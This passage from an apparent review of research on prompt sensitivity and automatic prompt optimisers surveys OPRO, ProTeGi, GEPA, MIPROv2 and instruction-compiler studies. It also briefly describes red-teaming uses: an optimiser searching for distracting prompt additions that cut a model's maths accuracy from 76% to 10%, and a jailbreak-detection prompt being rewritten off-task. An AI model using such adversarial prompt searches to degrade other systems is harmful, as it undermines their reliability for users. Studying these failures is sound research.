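*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation that doesn't depend on how a model was tuned. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into vectors, and the vector at the last position, the *hidden state*, determines the probabilities of the next token. Two prompts with the same meaning produce hidden states h₀ and h₁. If these are close together, the outputs should be similar.

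Liu and Chu make this precise with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope there. For a vector, the slope is a list of numbers called the gradient, one for each component. To a first approximation,

change in log probability ≈ gradient · (h₁ − h₀)

The dot stands for multiplying matching components and adding up the results. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), such a product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths:

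|change in log probability| ≤ length of gradient × distance between h₀ and h₁

Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.05. If the two states are 2 units apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.1, which changes the token's probability by about 10%. If they are 70 units apart, the limit is 3.5, so the probability could change by a factor of up to 33.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this growth, so the limit rose. Liu and Chu argue that language models push equivalent prompts apart, which allows their outputs to differ. They contrast this with an image classifier that mostly pulls pictures of the same class together as it processes them.

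But a high limit allows a large change without guaranteeing one. If the difference between the two states is at right angles to the gradient, the approximation gives no change, however far apart they are. The approximation also holds only for small steps, and 70 may not be small. The contrast with the classifier is unfair too, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. Hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distances between them even if the angles stayed the same.

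Liu and Chu also forced the two hidden states to be identical at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This result was nearly guaranteed, since the later layers then start from the same vector, but they take it as proof of cause.

In their measurements, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and paraphrases moved it least. This order is consistent with Romanou and colleagues' results, where damaged words lowered accuracy far more than paraphrases did. A likely reason is that a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens.

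In all but two small models, the template also explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. Some of the template's effect may be harmless, because templates can differ in the kind of token that naturally comes next. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the analysis covered only one token of the output.

A pilot experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests that responses can be just as uneven when the phrasing stays fixed and only a number changes. They took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of 10, testing each value as a minimum, a maximum and an approximate target. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail many prompts it had passed, even though the new limit is slightly easier to meet.

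### Which words act together

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break the model's output down by the words that contribute to it. They mask different combinations of words in a question and record the score of the right answer each time. An *interaction* is the part of the score that appears only when certain words are present together. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. For two words, the calculation is:

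interaction = score with both − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither

Larger groups follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting. A question with n words has 2ⁿ possible groups of words, but a few per cent of their interactions are enough to reproduce the model's score closely.

Qin and colleagues gave a model a question about which animal does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. When they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template, the model switched from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Changing the capitals had disrupted the combination of words that the right answer depends on.

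Across many questions, about half of the important interactions changed sign when the answer changed. Most were also unstable when the answer stayed the same, so answering two wordings of a question correctly doesn't show that the model reached the answer the same way both times.

Qin and colleagues measured this instability in 50 open models with a sensitivity score. Larger models were more stable, and so were models that use all their parameters for every token rather than routing each token to a few specialised parts. Worked examples also helped, and most of the benefit came from the first one. In all these cases, interactions between a few words were more stable, but those between many words were nearly as unstable.

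They also found that almost all chat-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models, which conflicts with the POSIX results for paraphrases. The type of change explains part of the conflict. Their main tests varied only details of the template, such as capitals and separators, and chat versions generally did well on templates under POSIX too. But Qin and colleagues got the same result with paraphrases of open-ended requests, so the measures must also differ. POSIX compares the probabilities of whole responses that the model wrote, while the interaction score measures relative changes in what pushes the model towards one correct token. It isn't yet clear which better predicts whether a user's instruction will fail after a rewording.

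The interaction method is also better at describing a failure than explaining it. Any function of masked words can be broken down exactly this way, so the exact match doesn't prove that the model computes its answer from these groups. Changes in the interactions can cancel out, so that the user sees no difference.

### Can anything predict the failure?

If prompts fail because their phrasing is unfamiliar, a measure of familiarity should predict which ones will fail. Dong and colleagues tested this on two small chat models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 600 prompts that each model had followed and 600 that it had not. They compared three predictors, all available before the model starts to answer. The first is the prompt's *perplexity*, which is low when the model predicts the text well. The second is the model's rating, from 0 to 9, of its confidence that it will follow the prompt. The third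 is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, which they trained on 400 other prompts.

They scored each predictor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the predictor gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen prompt that the model followed than to a randomly chosen prompt that it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

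| Predictor | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt perplexity | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Linear probe | 0.757 | 0.759 |

Perplexity was almost useless, which counts against the simplest version of the familiarity explanation. This evidence isn't decisive, because a prompt's perplexity also depends on its topic and length. Stated confidence did no better. The probe did much better, though it still ranked about one pair in four in the wrong order. Its score is also slightly inflated, because Dong and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts they scored it on.

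Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, had earlier found a direction in the hidden state that predicts, before the answer begins, whether the model will follow the instruction. A probe for this direction had an AUROC between about 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but was close to chance on types that were not in its training data. The direction is therefore not a general signal of compliance. Heo and colleagues link it more to how a prompt is phrased than to how hard the task is. When they shifted the hidden state along this direction, the models followed instructions slightly more often.

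A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) points out that a model that sometimes does one thing and sometimes another must encode the difference somewhere, so a probe should be compared with a predictor that uses only surface features of the prompt. In that study of how a model handles conflicting instructions, the best probe scored 0.97, only 17 points more than surface features could explain.

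The same doubt applies to the Qwen results. Some instructions, such as answering entirely in capitals, are harder than others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the harder ones. A stricter test would check whether the probe can pick out which rewordings of a single request fail.

*Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) reports that existing methods for estimating a model's uncertainty struggle most with subtle errors in instruction following, and that using the model's internal states helps somewhat but not enough in complex cases.

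### When would another wording help?

If the cause is narrow tuning data, a prompt phrased more like those data should work. Heo and colleagues' direction leads to a similar prediction, that a rewording helps if it moves the hidden state towards success. They suggest that this is why prompt engineering works.

On Liu and Chu's account, too, better wording could repair a prompt, since every wording produces a different hidden state and some will be better than others. But the account doesn't identify the better wordings in advance, so a developer would have to try many and score the results. It also implies that a repaired prompt may be as vulnerable to the next small change as the original was.

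If the role-label explanation is right, new words in the same place should do little. Chen and colleagues tested this on the arithmetic problems where Qwen2.5-72B had named 16.7% of errors. Replacing the audit instruction with a warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%, and a warning about arithmetic lowered it to zero. An instruction to restate and verify each result raised it to only 23.3%. The best of five paraphrases of the audit instruction reached 33.3%, still far below the 70% that the model achieved when the claim was marked as memory. An optimiser that rewrites only the instruction would not find that change.

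Qin and colleagues' results suggest that adding a worked example helps more than rephrasing. Chatterjee and colleagues likewise found that a single example almost always lowered POSIX substantially. But examples did little to stabilise interactions among many words, so an instruction that depends on such interactions may stay fragile even with an example.

None of these explanations gives reason to expect that a better prompt will help when the model can't reliably do the task in any wording. In Zhan and colleagues' test of exact word counts, the plainest instruction worked only about half the time, and none of the alternatives did noticeably better.

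## How does a prompt optimiser find a better prompt?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* that intuition is a poor guide to which wording will work best. They tested PaLM 2-L, a Google model without chat tuning, on school mathematics problems, placing a short instruction at the start of each answer. Accuracy was 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", and 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two.

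A chat-tuned model in the same study, text-bison, was less sensitive to the instruction. It scored 56.8% with no instruction and 68.5% with the best one any search found, while PaLM 2-L ranged from 34.0% to 80.2%.

### What the search maximises

Most prompt optimisers use two models. The *task model* has to do the task, and the *proposer model* writes candidate prompts for it. The same model can play both roles. The aim is to find

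best prompt = the p that maximises E[score(M(p, x), y)]

Here M is the task model, p is the prompt, and x is an input such as a user's request. Scoring also needs information y, such as the right answer or a list of limits. The score runs from 0 to 1, and E is the average over all the inputs the system will receive.

Nobody can calculate that average, because most of the inputs haven't arrived yet. Developers therefore split the data they have. The proposer model receives *training items*, often with the task model's errors on them. The optimiser uses *validation items* only to score the candidates and choose between them. The held-out test then measures the chosen prompt's performance.

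*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also limits the search to a budget of at most B *rollouts*. A rollout is one run of the system on one item, plus the scoring. In the paper's instruction-following experiment with Qwen3-8B, the budget was 3,593 rollouts and the validation set had 300 items, so the search could test at most eleven prompts on the full set.

A neural network's weights can change by tiny amounts, so training can follow a gradient, but words can't change that way. Soft prompts avoid this problem by using trained vectors instead of words, but training them requires access to the model's internals. The methods in this section need only the model's output, so they also work on commercial models.

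### Propose and rank

The simplest approach is to generate many instructions and keep the best. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that does this, called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). The proposer model receives a few pairs of inputs and outputs and suggests instructions that could have produced them. APE scores all the candidates on a small set of training items and drops the weak ones. It then tests the rest on more items, so most of the testing goes to promising candidates.

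APE can also generate variations on the best instructions and repeat the process. This improved the candidates overall, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so Zhou and colleagues left the step out by default.

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), the method of Yang and colleagues, gives the proposer model three training problems and the 20 best instructions so far, listed from worst to best with their scores. The model then has to write a different instruction that scores as high as possible. In each round, OPRO collects eight new instructions, scores them and updates the list.

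On the mathematics problems, OPRO started from "Let's solve the problem", which had a training accuracy of 60.5%. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% in the fourth round, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% in the sixth. OPRO took until round 107 to reach 80.2%, with an instruction that began "Take a deep breath". The proposer model's input included the scores but no explanation of why one instruction worked better than another.

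### Written criticism in place of a gradient

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, tried to give the search a direction. In ordinary training, a gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. In their method, ProTeGi, a written criticism of the prompt takes its place. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the prompt on 64 training items and collect the errors.
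2. Give the proposer model four errors at a time and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. Ask for an edited prompt that addresses each reason.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each edited prompt.
5. Score a random eight of the new prompts from each parent, and keep the best four overall.

Like FormatSpread, ProTeGi saves tests by concentrating on promising candidates. It treats the choice as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. One version always tests the prompt with the highest value of

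average score so far + c × √(log t ÷ n)

where t is the number of steps so far, n is the number of items that the prompt has had, and c controls how strongly the search favours prompts with few tests. Suppose c is 2 and t is 100. A prompt that averages 0.70 over 10 items has a value of 0.70 + 1.36 = 2.06, and one that averages 0.75 over 40 items has a value of 0.75 + 0.68 = 1.43. The first prompt gets the next test, because its true average is much less certain. On one task, this rule led to a final score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 when the same budget was spread evenly. (The measure was F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

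Unlike a gradient, a criticism doesn't specify the size of the change, so the proposer model decides how much to rewrite. A criticism can also suggest the wrong change. In one example, the prompt asked whether a message was a jailbreak attack, meaning an attempt to get round an AI system's protections. The task model missed a message that asked for common child grooming techniques for a school project. The proposer model criticised the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreak attacks, and its new prompt asked whether a message was related to child grooming. The new prompt would correct that error but change the task, and only the scoring step can reject it.

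Test scores peaked after about three rounds on all four tasks, which Pryzant and colleagues think may be due to overfitting. They also report the highest test score among the final prompts, which somewhat inflates their results because it uses the test data to select the prompt.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to systems with several steps. Suppose one model call answers a question and a second evaluates the answer. TextGrad first asks a model how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. It then gives a model the prompt, the answer and this criticism, and asks how the prompt should change. Another call rewrites the prompt. In longer chains, TextGrad passes criticism backwards in the same way, and a component that feeds several others gets criticism based on all of them.

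In one example, the original prompt asked the model to think step by step and give the answer in a set format. The optimised prompt told it to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and double-check the count. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. These instructions are a procedure for counting problems, so the optimiser added information about the task as well as changing the phrasing.

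### Choosing combinations of instructions and examples

MIPROv2, a widely used optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues compared with their own, first generates a set of instructions and collects worked examples from the system's successful runs on training items. It then searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. In their comparison, it had 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples to choose from, which gives 324 combinations for a single prompt and 324², or about 105,000, for a system with two prompts.

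MIPROv2 tests only some of these and fits a statistical model to the scores. The model, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, compares how common each option is in high-scoring and low-scoring trials, then suggests combinations of options that are more typical of the high-scoring trials. MIPROv2 writes all the instructions before this search begins, so it can't fix one that is almost right.

Earlier studies often found that choosing better examples helped more than rewriting instructions. Agrawal and colleagues think this has changed, partly because newer models are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own output. Better models can't be the whole explanation, because on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, MIPROv2 still gained slightly more with examples than without them (5.6 points against 4.1), while Agrawal and colleagues' method gained 12.2 with instructions alone.

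### Reflection and a pool of prompts

That method, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), gives the proposer model more evidence about each failure and keeps a varied pool of prompts. In each round, it picks one prompt from the pool and runs it on three training items. The proposer model then receives the prompt, a record of what the system did, the scores, and written feedback. For instruction following, the feedback lists which constraints the response met and which it missed. The proposer model must then write a new instruction that includes any specialised facts about the task and any strategy that worked.

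GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three items. If the score improves, GEPA tests the prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

To choose the next prompt to rewrite, GEPA finds the prompts with the highest score on each validation item. It excludes any prompt that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other does at least as well on every item and better on at least one. It then picks one of the rest at random, with a higher chance for prompts that have the top score on more items.

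An invented example shows why a prompt with a lower average may stay in the pool. The seed prompt is "Carry out the user's request", and there are four validation items. The score for each is the share of its limits that the response meets:

- a product review of at least 150 words that uses "sturdy" at least twice
- a letter of at least 200 words that ends with a set postscript
- a list of names as valid JSON, with nothing else in the output
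- a notice of at most 50 words, entirely in capitals

GEPA runs the seed prompt on three training items, and the feedback shows that the model met the first limit in each request but missed the second. The proposer model writes that the prompt never mentions limits. Rewrite 1 is "List every limit in the request, write the answer, and check it against the list." It scores higher than the seed prompt on the training items and enters the pool. On the validation items, the review and the letter now meet both limits, but the model also prints its list, which takes the notice over 50 words.

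In the next round, GEPA happens to pick the seed prompt again, with different training items. This time the feedback shows that the model put an introduction before its JSON. Rewrite 2 reads, "Output only the requested text, with nothing before or after it."

| Prompt | Review | Letter | JSON | Notice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rewrite 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
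| Rewrite 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Rewrite 2 dominates the seed prompt, so GEPA drops the seed. It doesn't dominate Rewrite 1, which is still the best on the review and the letter. Each rewrite leads on two items, so GEPA is equally likely to pick either as the next parent. If it picks Rewrite 1, the next criticism may be about the printed list, and a new prompt could tell the model to check the limits silently and output only the requested text. That prompt might pass all four items. A search that kept only the prompt with the best average score would have lost the instruction to check the limits.

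Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's rule for choosing prompts on four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B. The average score rose by 12.4 points with this rule, by 6.1 when the search always rewrote the best prompt so far, and by 5.1 when it kept the best four prompts.

The pool may have made little difference on the instruction-following benchmark. GEPA found its best prompt there after 678 rollouts. Testing the seed prompt and one rewrite on 300 validation items takes 600 rollouts, so the best prompt seems to have been the first rewrite to enter the pool, produced when the seed prompt was the only one to choose from.

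One series of rewrites shows what GEPA adds to a prompt. The task is to turn a user's private query into a request that is safe to send to an outside model. The seed prompt, a short description of this task, scored 82.3. The first successful rewrite added rules for replacing names, places and dates with general terms, and scored 91.0. Later versions added advice on fictional characters, company names and quotations, and scored 94.4 and 94.7. Some of this advice came from individual training items, and one late version includes a person's full name as an example of what to remove.

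An optimiser can also search for prompts that make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to look for additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics without contradicting the task. It found a prompt with stray facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins, which cut accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model had misread the format instruction and mostly ended its responses with the placeholder instead of a number, so the drop is weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

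### How much to change at once

GEPA can replace a whole prompt in one step, and a rewrite that fixes one problem may delete a rule that was working. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (Sharma and Henley, 2026) limits each edit to one of five fixed sections of the prompt: the model's role, the context, the task details, the constraints and the output format. A critic model suggests improvements to one section at a time, with the rest of the prompt as background. The method then adds the suggestions to the section, has a model remove repetition, and reassembles the prompt.

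The experiments used two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and multiple-choice questions. On science questions, optimising the prompt raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.1% for Llama and from 70.7% to 73.0% for Mistral, compared with an unoptimised prompt that had the same sections. TextGrad, which doesn't work section by section, made little difference. But it differs in other ways too, so these results don't show that working section by section caused the gain. A fairer comparison would apply the same critic to the whole prompt.

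A smaller edit is safer only if it is the right kind for the task. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) examined nearly 20,000 pairs of consecutive prompts from runs of MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA. The runs covered five task models, including GPT-5.2, and 11 benchmarks. For each kind of edit, they compared the change in accuracy when the optimiser made that edit with the change when it didn't.

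A raw comparison would be misleading, because optimisers tend to add instructions after failures. Gong and Wen therefore estimated how likely each edit was, given the prompt's length, its accuracy and other features beforehand. They gave more weight to cases where the optimiser did something unlikely, which makes the two groups more alike. Their main analysis used the 2,095 pairs from MIPROv2, and four associations survived a correction for the number of tests:

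| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| More encouragement to monitor its own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |
| More redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential | −6.0 points |
| Adding phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Adding phrases such as "concisely" or "avoid" | Logic | −8.3 points |

Whether a prompt feature was linked to higher or lower accuracy often depended on the task. For example, encouraging the model to monitor its reasoning was linked to slightly lower accuracy on commonsense questions, though that result was not statistically significant after the correction.

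These associations don't prove that the edits caused the changes, since optimisers often make several edits at once. The mathematics result comes mostly from one benchmark, and the models started at about 97% on mathematics, so their scores could fall much further than they could rise. Gong and Wen use word count as a check on redundant information and report that the two agree, but on sequential tasks extra words were associated with a gain of 9.7 points and redundant information with a loss of 6.0. They also describe the sequential group as two benchmarks in one place and a single benchmark in another.

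All 11 benchmarks test reasoning, and none measures instruction following directly. But phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not" are what an optimiser would add to make a model keep to a limit. If such phrases can lower accuracy on other tasks, the repaired prompt needs testing on those tasks as well as on the instruction that failed.

### Does the proposer model find the real cause?

Methods based on criticism assume that the proposer model can tell why the task model failed. In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) doubted this. They compared several methods using the same starting prompts and search procedure, with GPT-4 as the proposer model and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat as task models. On many tasks, paraphrasing the best prompts worked about as well as criticising and rewriting them.

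They then replaced the real errors with fake ones by flipping the task model's answers, and gave GPT-4 a sample of these to explain. If the search depended on correctly diagnosing the model's errors, this should have ruined it. On three of four tasks, the prompts improved about as much as with real errors, and on the fourth the best scores were still close.

From the second round on, more than half of GPT-4's criticism repeated points it had already made about earlier versions of the same prompt. In a task about counting objects, GPT-4 often warned that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one, even when the prompt already covered this. Ma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was making educated guesses from its general knowledge of the task.

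Some of those guesses were useful. Ma and colleagues took prompts from the first two rounds of criticism and searched through paraphrases of them, which worked better on most tasks than either method alone. Criticism improved the content of the prompts, but GPT-4 rarely found a wording that suited the task model on the first try.

The task models often ignored new instructions as well. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 insert a simple extra instruction into the prompts, such as one to include the word "Alright" in the response. Llama-2 followed it less than half the time in most rounds, and GPT-3.5 less than 30% of the time. When the models did follow it, they often broke the existing format rules. This is a serious problem for repairing instruction following, because an optimiser mostly adds instructions, which the task model also has to follow.

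A worked example helped much more than an order to follow instructions strictly. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 break the task into small steps and write a demonstration of how to follow each one. With this prompt, Llama-2's accuracy on counting objects was 88.5%, compared with 45.5% for the best prompt from the criticism methods. When they replaced the demonstration with an order to follow every detail strictly, accuracy fell to 38.5%.

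Later work partly addresses this doubt. GEPA gives its proposer model feedback that can identify exactly which limit a response missed, so the model has less to infer. Agrawal and colleagues also found that a prompt optimised entirely with Qwen3-8B, a small model, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points, so its rules were useful beyond the errors of one model. But they did not repeat the test with fake errors, and general advice about a task could transfer just as well as a correct diagnosis. The section-by-section method also suggests that general advice may help, since Sharma and Henley's formula for the critic includes the text of the prompt but none of the task model's errors.

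## How much of the loss does a rewritten prompt recover?

A rewritten prompt can recover most of a lost score when the model's answer is correct but in the wrong form. It recovers much less when the prompt contains too many demands at once, and usually nothing when the model lacks the information needed to answer. Few studies measure a loss and its repair on the same scale. The clearest measurement comes from prompts with long lists of instructions.

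### Twenty instructions at once

Anand and Chattaraj drew their lists of 1 to 20 instructions at random from a pool of 22, which covers format, length, word choice, structure, reasoning and content. For example, one instruction is to use the word "therefore" and another is to ask no questions. The *follow rate* is the share of the instructions that a response meets. These are the average follow rates on open-ended requests for advice, in per cent:

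| Model | 1 instruction | 5 instructions | 16 instructions | 20 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 84.5 | 25.9 | 20.0 |

The models are nearly equal up to five instructions. After that, GPT-5-mini falls much faster than the other two.

Part of this loss is unavoidable because some of the instructions contradict each other. In the list of impossible pairs, JSON clashes with nine other instructions, all-lowercase text with three, and a code fence around the whole response with two. The last pair is a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A response to all 22 instructions would therefore have to break at least four: JSON, lowercase text, the code fence and one of the word limits. When a prompt contains 20 of the 22, a response can follow at most 16 to 18 of them, depending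 on which two are missing. On average, the highest possible follow rate is about 82%.

GPT-5-mini's steep fall seems to come from the number of instructions. The ceiling can't explain why it does so much worse than Sonnet, because all three models face that ceiling. Conflicts between instructions in general don't seem to explain the gap either, since GPT-5-mini had fewer significant conflicts than the other two models when Anand and Chattaraj tested the instructions in pairs.

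### What one rewrite brings back

The repair is a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rewrites the list of instructions before the task model receives it. Anand and Chattaraj call this an *instruction compiler*. It groups the instructions by type, starting with reasoning and ending with format, and merges any that overlap. Where two conflict, it notes which one has priority. The result is a numbered checklist that ends with an instruction to verify every item. The compiler has to run only once for each list, however many requests use it.

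Suppose the list says to output valid JSON, avoid the word "however", use at most 50 words and begin with "Answer:". The compiler would put the opening word first, then the banned word, the length and the format. It would also note that JSON conflicts with the opening "Answer:" and give one of them priority, say JSON. The note can help the model follow one of these two instructions, but no output can satisfy both.

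The added demands cause the loss, but the repair changes little beyond the prompt's order, layout and wording. The compiler's own prompt forbids it to add or remove constraints, though it does add priority notes and a final instruction to verify.

These are the average gains over lists of 8, 12, 16 and 20 instructions:

| Model | Gain in follow rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +11.0 points | +7.9 to +14.5 |
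| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.3 points | +1.2 to +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.2 points | −4.7 to +2.2 |

The intervals account for many responses sharing one compiled prompt, since a single lucky rewrite can improve all of them. The small drop for Sonnet looked significant (p = 0.03) in a test that treated every response as independent, but the p-value rose to 0.49 when Anand and Chattaraj resampled whole lists.

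They had predicted much larger gains. Before the experiment, they registered that they expected the compiler to recover at least half of the loss, with an effect size of at least 0.5. The effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains, and the largest was 0.43, for GPT-5-mini.

The recovery share shows how far the compiler fell short of recovering half. With 20 instructions, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's follow rate from 20.4% to 32.2%, and with a single instruction the rate had been 96.4%:

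recovery share = (0.322 − 0.204) ÷ (0.964 − 0.204) ≈ 0.16

Using the 82% ceiling instead of the single-instruction score raises the share of the loss recovered only to 0.19. The same calculation as for GPT-5-mini gives 0.10 for Gemini and −0.20 for Sonnet. Even with the rewritten prompt, GPT-5-mini failed to follow two thirds of its instructions.

### Is it the rewriting that helps?

A compiled prompt is longer than the original and has a different order, and either change might help by itself. Anand and Chattaraj therefore tested two controls. One pads the original prompt with extra text, and the other sorts the instructions by category without rewriting them. These are the follow rates with 20 instructions, in per cent:

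| Version of the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7 | 45.3 | 20.4 |
| Padded | 48.6 | 48.2 | 21.2 |
| Sorted by category | 50.1 | 46.3 | 21.4 |
| Compiled | 56.0 | 50.3 | 32.2 |

For GPT-5-mini, the controls are convincing evidence that padding and sorting don't explain most of the gain. Each added about one point, while the full rewrite added nearly twelve. The evidence is weaker for Gemini, where padding alone produced 2.9 of the 5.0 points gained.

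Sonnet's results are the strangest. Sorting the instructions, a pure surface change, lowered its score by 12.6 points, and padding lowered it by 14.1. The compiled prompt beat both controls but did worse than the random list it started from. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model works out the structure of the list by itself, so a rewrite adds nothing. That would explain a gain of zero, but not why sorting the rules lowered Sonnet's score so much, since their order should have little effect on a model that organises them itself.

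### Do weaker models gain more?

In the main experiment, models with lower original follow rates gained more. To check this within each company's range, Anand and Chattaraj ran nine models on lists of 20 instructions. The smallest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gained 9.0, 6.0 and 7.0 points. The largest, Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro, changed by −2.0, +4.0 and −1.0 points. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the original follow rate and the gain was −0.85.

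That correlation arises partly because the gain is the compiled score minus the original score. A model whose original score was low by chance will look both weak and easy to improve. Each model was also run only once. The comparison with padding and sorting is better evidence, because all the versions share the same original score.

The trend also does not hold for GPT-5-nano, the smallest OpenAI model, which gained about half as much as GPT-5-mini. A model may need a certain level of ability to make use of a clearer prompt.

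Which models are weak at following instructions also depends on the task. When asked to write code, GPT-5-mini followed 44.3% of 20 instructions, almost the same as Sonnet's 44.7% and well above Gemini's 34.4%. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's general reputation to decide whether it needs a rewritten prompt.

Anand and Chattaraj compared the compiler with a random list, which few careful developers would use, and not with a prompt that a competent person had organised by hand. Anyone may be able to get part of GPT-5-mini's 11-point gain by tidying the prompt for ten minutes.

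### Three kinds of headroom

In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) sort *headroom*, the room for improvement on a task, by what causes the remaining errors. There is *knowledge headroom* when the model lacks a fact or skill, *physical headroom* when it runs out of space for its input or output, and *protocol headroom* when it misreads the instructions or answers in the wrong format. They argue that prompt optimisation can repair only protocol errors.

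The main experiments used the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash to test four families of prompt optimiser on three business-style tasks: financial analysis, contract extraction and mathematics. Two of the families treat the prompt as a set of parts, such as the role, the constraints and the examples, and search for a better combination. The third is GEPA. The fourth, ESPO, proposes several rewrites and tests whether any is reliably better.

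None of the rewritten prompts produced a significant gain on this model. On financial analysis, the plain prompt scored 0.667 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GEPA scored 0.002 above its same-day baseline. Repeated runs of one prompt on the same day differed by up to 0.007, so a difference of 0.002 is not evidence of a gain.

Some searches lowered scores sharply. One optimiser first adjusted the prompt to the model's supposed weaknesses, and three of the five runs that started from that prompt on financial analysis ended with scores of around 0.13. All twelve runs that started from the plain prompt stayed close to that prompt's score.

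Yang and Li tested physical headroom by limiting the output to 150 tokens. The score fell to 0.15, and no optimiser raised it. To test knowledge headroom, they used hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The model got about 10% right. GEPA added rules about chemical notation and perturbation theory to the prompt, but these rules did not help with new questions. On GPQA Diamond, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without finding a prompt worth keeping.

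These null results support the conclusion about knowledge better than the one about business tasks. The business tasks had only 5 examples for the search, 8 for validation and 20 for the held-out test. The first round on Humanity's Last Exam had only 30 questions, and every method got two or three right. If an optimiser had doubled the model's true accuracy from 10% to 20%, the model would still have got three or fewer right about one time in eight. But a second round with 100 questions also found no significant difference, and GPQA Diamond had 190 questions.

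The service was another source of error. The same prompt scored 0.87 on GPQA Diamond and then 0.65 two days later. Yang and Li attribute the drop to a temporary change by the provider. If a developer had installed an optimised prompt between those two tests, the prompt would have appeared to lower the score by 22 percentage points.

The one large gain in the study was on gpt-6, where GEPA raised the score for financial analysis. Yang and Li report a gain of 0.14, but the scores printed beside that figure, 0.7039 before and 0.8914 after, differ by 0.19. The smaller figure is probably right, because an appendix gives the optimised prompt's score as 0.8441, which makes the gain 0.14. That also matches their breakdown of the gain, with about 0.035 from rules that copied the scoring rubric and 0.105 from better instructions.

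That gain doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of headroom. The better instructions clarified the order of the calculations and the meaning of accounting terms. The model could presumably do the arithmetic, fit its answer in the space available and follow a format, but it lacked information about what the task's designers wanted. Tursio's prompts for GPT-4.1 also left requirements unstated. Unstated requirements need a separate category, because adding them to the prompt can improve results even for a very strong model.

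The gpt-6 result also shows that one failed search doesn't prove that no better prompt exists. ESPO kept the original prompt on the same model and task.

Yang and Li offer little direct evidence for the other half of their claim, that prompts repair protocol errors, because the strong models they tested made few such errors to begin with. Studies of older and smaller models provide better evidence.

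### Right answer, wrong form

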